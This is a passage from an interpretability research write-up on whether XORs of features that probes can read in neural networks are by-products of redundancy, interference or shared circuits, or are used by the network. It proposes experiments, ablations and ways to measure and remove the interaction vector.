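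They disagree more fundamentally about what counts as the direction a network uses. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden space of the copying network can make the misleading direction take over the role of h₃. Calling that direction misleading therefore assumes that the original units are the natural ones. Makelov and colleagues consider the corresponding assumption reasonable in GPT-2 because attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work.

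They recommend searching in the residual stream, since every update to a token passes through it, and checking more than a direction's effect on the output. However, intervening on an XOR can mislead even in the residual stream, because it can create a combination of features that no input produces. If x and y are the basic features and z is their XOR, changing only z turns (x, y, z) = (0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1). A neuron that computes ReLU(z − x − y) outputs 0 for all four real inputs but 1 for this combination. Such a neuron could make the output respond to the intervention even if the XOR never affects the intact network.

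## Experiments that would separate incidental from intentional XORs

Intervening on one network can make an incidental XOR look intentional, or the reverse, and it can't establish how the XOR arose. The explanations also differ on when an XOR should appear, so an experimenter can learn more by varying the network and its training. The table applies each explanation to the XOR of two readable features, a and b. Most entries are inferred from the mechanisms rather than taken from predictions by the explanations' proponents.

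| Explanation | More copies or width | Three-way XORs | Ablating the components that write a | Removing the interaction vector | Distillation or sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy with random mixing | XOR is easier to read | Fainter than pairs, but readable if few features vary | XOR fades in step with a | No specific harm | XOR fades if spare copies disappear |
| Interference | XOR is harder to read if features share fewer parts | Very faint | XOR can vanish while a stays readable, if the ablated parts also carry b | No harm, perhaps a slight gain | XOR fades |
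| Shared circuits | XOR is easier to read | Readable, with much larger errors | XOR fades in step with a, as do useful ANDs involving a | Harm only if the network uses some AND or OR of a and b | XOR stays while the neurons remain shared |
| Usefulness | Little change | Only the useful ones | XOR fades in step with a, and the loss rises | Loss rises wherever the XOR matters | XOR stays |

Redundancy and interference predict opposite effects when a network has to handle more features at the same width. Under redundancy, XORs produced by random mixing should become harder to read because each feature gets fewer dimensions. Hoagy suggested that under interference they might become more visible, because the features would depend more on each other. Three-way XORs are less informative because they could be fainter than two-way XORs under every explanation. Only removing the interaction vector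 directly tests whether the network uses the XOR.

### Small tasks with no use for an XOR

Hoagy proposed training a network on a small artificial task with a distinct set of features and no reason to learn their XORs, then probing for the XORs. Nobody appears to have published exactly this test, but Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi ran a similar one in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024). Their inputs formed four clusters around random points in a high-dimensional space. They trained a network with one hidden layer to predict a label that was true for two of the clusters and false for the other two.

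There are three ways to split four clusters into two pairs. If the trained label is a and another split is b, the remaining one is a⊕b, and the network needs neither b nor a⊕b to predict a. Linear classifiers could recover the untrained splits well from the hidden layer. During training, these splits became easier to recover in ReLU networks but harder to recover in networks that used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends.

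Alleman and colleagues traced the difference to how single neurons learn. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that activate it, so training strengthens whatever preference its initial weights gave it. A tanh neuron learns little from inputs that already drive it strongly in either direction, which evens out its responses to clusters with the same label. When they capped the ReLU at 1, so that it also levelled off at both ends, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks.

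In a second version, the networks learned both a and b, but not a⊕b. The researchers fixed the output weights in advance and connected half of the hidden neurons to both labels. In the ReLU networks, each of those neurons came to respond mainly to one of the four clusters. Such a neuron computes roughly an AND, so it adds to the interaction vector even though no output requires an interaction.

Four random points in a high-dimensional space don't form a square, so a linear classifier can read the XOR from the inputs before any training. The experiment therefore shows how training affects an unneeded XOR that already exists, and the effect depends on the activation function. Many language models use functions such as GELU that, like ReLU, have no upper limit, so they may also preserve such XORs. This means a network doesn't necessarily use an XOR that becomes easier to read during training.

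Hermann and Lampinen's experiment used separate bits as inputs. The XORs of these bits were not readable at the start, but the layer was too narrow for random mixing to make them readable. Therefore, neither experiment tests the redundancy account.

*Compressed Computation* provides a test for shared circuits, because its task required ANDs but no XORs. Training did not produce separate circuits even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each of the 4,950 ANDs its own. So extra width doesn't necessarily remove the XORs that shared circuits make readable. For three inputs, the neurons fall into eight classes instead of four, which is enough to read any function of the three. However, Newgas notes that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs.

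### Weights built by hand

Hoagy also suggested constructing a network's weights by hand, which would rule out any effect of training. If a probe could still read XORs from such a network, they would have to be by-products. Roger's experiment on the redundancy account ruled out training in the same way, by using ten random layers that had not been trained to compute XORs.

A suitable network for testing interference already exists. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt their network of 50 neurons and 100 features from hand-designed codes. The copy is defined by a list of which neurons belong to each feature's code and only three adjustable numbers: the weight from a feature to the neurons in its code, the weight to all other neurons, and the scale of the readout. Its loss was about 1.12 times that of the trained network. They did not look for XORs in it.

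The second of those numbers should control the XORs. In the trained network it averages −0.02. If it is zero and each feature is 0 or 1, no neuron receives a negative input, so the ReLU changes nothing, the features add exactly, and the interaction vector is zero for every pair. At −0.02, each neuron that belongs to only one of two features' codes contributes −0.02 to their interaction vector, and at −0.04 it contributes −0.04. For pairs whose codes overlap, an experimenter could therefore create, remove or strengthen the XOR by changing this one number. That would show that interference is enough to make XORs readable, but not that it does so in language models.

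### Ablating the parts that compute a

Hoagy also proposed removing the neurons and attention heads that matter most for computing a, then checking whether a probe can still detect a⊕b. Hoagy was less confident in this test, because the ablation might be too strong and delete even an intentional XOR, or too weak and leave some of the signal.

A partial ablation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it reduces the strength of a to a fraction ρ of its normal value. In a random ReLU neuron, the interaction is proportional to the product of the weights on a and b, so it also shrinks to a fraction ρ. Now consider a circuit built specifically for XOR, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). Its output is 0 when both features are off, ρ when only a is on, 1 when only b is on, and 1 − ρ when both are on. Its interaction is therefore

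(1 − ρ) − ρ − 1 + 0 = −2ρ,

which shrinks in the same proportion. The XOR fades in step with a whether it is a by-product or the purpose of the circuit.

A more informative test would be to ablate only the parts that carry both a and b, leaving other sources of a in place. If the XOR comes from competition within those parts, it should mostly disappear while a stays readable. If a later layer computes the XOR from a and b, it should weaken only as much as a and b do. No one seems to have published either version of this test for an XOR.

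### Distillation and sparsity

Gwern predicted that distillation and training that encourages sparsity would remove XORs that have no clear use. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate the original, and the outcome depends on the student. If the student is as wide and redundant as the original, its own nonlinear layers can produce new XORs as by-products, so an unused XOR could be readable in both networks even though the student didn't learn it from the original. The experimenter would need to train students of several widths and look for XORs that disappear in the narrow ones while the outputs still match the original's.

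The student also needs its own random starting weights. If it shares the teacher's, distillation can evidently transfer features that the imitated outputs don't need, possibly including an unused XOR. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher network learned to classify handwritten digits. A student trained only to match three extra outputs of the teacher, which had no role in classification, then recognised over 50% of the test digits, compared with 10% for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that both networks in this set-up start from the same weights, and that the student can learn from random noise without seeing a digit.

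A result about unlearning gives some support to Gwern's prediction. A model trained to suppress an ability, such as understanding Korean or doing arithmetic, usually relearns it quickly, which suggests that some of the underlying information remains. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that a randomly initialized student distilled from such a model relearned the ability substantially more slowly. Distillation can therefore fail to transfer information that the teacher holds but doesn't express in its outputs, though the researchers did not test whether this applies to XORs.

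The closest evidence on sparsity is equally indirect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared transformers in which most weights are zero with ordinary ones of similar loss. The smallest circuits that could perform simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models, and removing these circuits severely impaired performance on the tasks. A neuron that reads fewer features can mix fewer pairs of them, so sparse models should have fewer accidental XORs. One could test this by checking that has_alice and has_not are equally readable in a sparse and a dense model, then probing both models for has_alice⊕has_not.

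Since sparse training and narrow students reduce both spare copies and interference, losing the XOR would not show which had produced it.

### A design with matched controls

A more decisive experiment would use networks in which the experimenter knows whether the XOR is useful. A good starting point is the basic experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, which used 32 random input bits, four hidden layers and ten random seeds.

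The experiment trains networks in pairs, with the same starting weights and the same inputs. Both networks in a pair must output all 32 bits, but the first must also output a⊕b and the second c⊕d, where a, b, c and d are four of the bits. The two tasks are equally hard, and a⊕b serves as a positive control in the first network and a negative control in the second. If the networks didn't have to output all 32 bits, training could discard some of them, which would leave more room for the XORs of the rest.

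In the negative control, a⊕b should be useless and not merely dispensable, because a network can come to rely on an XOR it doesn't need. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analysed a ReLU network whose label was the XOR of two inputs but could also be read directly from a third. When the third input's magnitude was below √(2/3), or about 0.82, the network learned the XOR route faster and came to rely on it. Independent random bits avoid this problem because a⊕b then has no relation to any output of the negative control.

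To vary redundancy, the experimenter can train networks with hidden layers of 64, 256 and 1,024 neurons. By the earlier counting estimate, 32 bits and the XORs of all their pairs need 528 dimensions, so if random mixing is responsible, the XORs that the task doesn't need should be readable only at the largest width. But width also affects how a network learns, so a second set of networks should keep 1,024 neurons and use 16, 32 or 64 input bits, for which the estimates are 136, 528 and 2,080 dimensions. Probing each network both before and after training would show how much of any XOR came from the random starting weights.

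The number of seeds matters because networks can compute an XOR in several ways. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) examined 296 networks that had learned XOR with just two ReLU neurons, and identified six qualitatively different solutions. The strength of the XOR can depend on the solution. Consider two networks that both compute it exactly:

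- One has neurons ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). The part of its interaction vector that lies outside the span of the two features' effects is twice as long as the average effect of a.
- The other has neurons ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1). The same ratio is only 0.8.

A single positive control could therefore give a misleading idea of how strong a useful XOR should be.

### Measuring the XOR and removing it

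Held-out log-loss is a better measure than accuracy here. If the features are balanced and simply add, the baseline log-loss is ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), so a value reliably below that is evidence of an interaction, even when accuracy is under 75%.

The probe needs a lot of data. With d weights and N training inputs, an unpenalised probe's log-loss on new inputs is typically about d/(2N) above the best possible value. With 1,024 neurons and 100,000 inputs, the excess is 0.005 nats. If the scatter is normally distributed, a signal that lowers the loss by 0.005 nats has a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation and an accuracy of only 54%. This set-up could therefore detect interactions far too weak to pass the 75% test in Marks's control.

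To remove the interaction while keeping a and b, the experimenter can use the ±1 coding, in which the four means are μ + aA + bB + abI and I is a quarter of the interaction vector. The experimenter estimates I on one set of inputs and, on another set, replaces each activation h with

h − ab·I.

The four means now have the additive form μ + aA + bB. The average effects of a and b and the scatter around each mean are unchanged. Projecting out the direction of I would also delete everything else the network represents along it.

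For comparison, the experimenter subtracts ab·r, where r is a random vector of the same length as I. Random directions may differ from those along which real activations vary, so a second comparison should use the interaction vector of another unneeded pair, rescaled to the length of I.

Removing I is informative in the second or third hidden layer, where later layers could still use the XOR, ignore it or compute it again. At the last hidden layer, the output for a⊕b is a linear function of the activations, and removing I gives the two XOR classes the same mean. The loss on that output must then rise to at least 0.69 whatever the network has learned, so removing I there only checks that the code works.

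### Reading the results

The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate three possible outcomes for an XOR of unknown status. "Rise" is the largest increase in log-loss on any output, in nats, measured in the wide network.

| Reading | Probe's log-loss, narrow network | Probe's log-loss, wide network | Rise, interaction removed | Rise, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of redundancy | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
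| The network uses the XOR | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.600 | 0.001 |
| The network uses another combination of a and b | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.001 |

The by-product reading requires a positive control. If removing I at the same layer does little damage in networks that must output a⊕b, the test can't detect use there, and a null result for another XOR isn't evidence that it is unused. The by-product reading also requires that the XOR not return in a later layer. The other two readings require the damage from removing I to exceed the damage from each comparison vector by more than the variation between seeds.

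If removing I and subtracting a random vector each raised the loss by 0.3, the experiment would not support any of the three readings. It would show only that the network is sensitive to changes of that size. Removing only a tenth or a quarter of I might then reveal a difference.

### Shared circuits

The small rise in the last row of the table follows from what AND and XOR have in common. With a and b coded as ±1,

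a AND b = ¼(1 + a + b + ab), and a⊕b = ½(1 − ab).

The formulas for AND and XOR both contain the term ab, so removing the XOR also changes the AND. Without ab, the formula for AND gives ¾ when both features are true, ¼ when one is, and −¼ when neither is. A threshold of ½ still classifies all four cases correctly, although the margin is halved in three of them. The formula for XOR gives ½ in every case, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

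Suppose an output multiplies the distance from ½ by 10 and converts the result to a probability. The removal then raises the log-loss from 0.007 to 0.059 for AND and from 0.007 to 0.693 for XOR, so the increase is about 13 times as large for XOR.

The size of the rise alone isn't a reliable guide, because a network might use the XOR only weakly. The pattern across the four cases is more specific, because an output that uses AND gets worse in three cases and slightly better when both features are false, whereas one that uses XOR gets worse in all four.

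In Newgas's circuit, the same neurons are also used for many other pairs, and the interaction vectors of two pairs may overlap. Removing the vector for "Alice" and "not" could then harm a useful AND of "not" and some other word. The experimenter can test for this by measuring the loss on tasks that involve only the other pair. If the loss rises as much on those tasks as on everything else, the damage is not evidence that the network uses has_alice⊕has_not.

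### Copies that survive the removal

Subtracting ab·I removes the linearly readable XOR from every direction of one activation vector, even if that vector holds several copies. In a transformer, however, other tokens may carry the same XOR. Every token that follows both "Alice" and "not" has access to both words, and a later attention head can fetch their XOR from any of those tokens, so it has to be removed from all of them.

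Removing the XOR leaves a and b in place, so later layers could compute it again. To check for this, the experimenter also has to train a new probe at each later layer. If the probe's log-loss is 0.69 just after the removal but falls back to 0.25 two layers later, an unchanged output doesn't show whether the network uses the XOR. Repeating the removal at every later layer would remove any recomputed copy.

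Language models may also correct small disturbances. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, argue that models correct errors in individual features, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that their evidence comes from perturbing activations. This correction could undo the removal of a faint XOR before the removal affected the output. Testing with a random vector might not reveal this, since the model might correct features and random directions differently.

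After the removal, the two XOR classes have the same mean, but their scatter may still differ. A nonlinear layer could use that difference even though no linear probe can detect it. A nonlinear probe would not settle the question, because it could compute the XOR itself. The network might therefore still use the XOR even if every other check suggested that it didn't.

A rise in loss can be ambiguous too, because removing the interaction can raise the loss even if the network never used the XOR as information. Suppose interference slightly weakens feature a when b is present, and a later layer has learned to add back the missing amount whenever it detects both. With the interaction removed, the later layer would still add that amount and make feature a too strong. The resulting errors should mainly concern a itself, not outputs that depend on whether exactly one feature is true.

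### Features used only on rare inputs

Averaging over many texts can hide an XOR that the network uses on only a few of them. If a network uses a⊕b on one input in a thousand, and removing the XOR raises the loss on that input by 0.69, the average rise is 0.0007. That is less than the effect of the random vector in the invented table. A test set of 600 texts, the number Marks held out, would on average contain fewer than one such input.

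A better approach is to rank a large collection of texts by how much more damage the removal does than the random vector does. The experimenter can look for a property that the worst-affected texts share, then write new texts with that property and repeat the test on them, since the original texts could have ranked highest by chance.

Gwern's proposal to delete the XORs and test in-context learning is another way to look for an occasional use. The prompt could contain examples labelled with has_alice⊕has_not, followed by an unlabelled one. If a model solves such prompts, and removing the interaction vector makes it fail while removing a random vector does not, the model can use the XOR when a prompt requires it. But the XOR it uses might still be a by-product of random mixing. To show that the XOR is intentional, an experimenter would also need evidence that such prompts affected the training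 loss often enough to maintain it.
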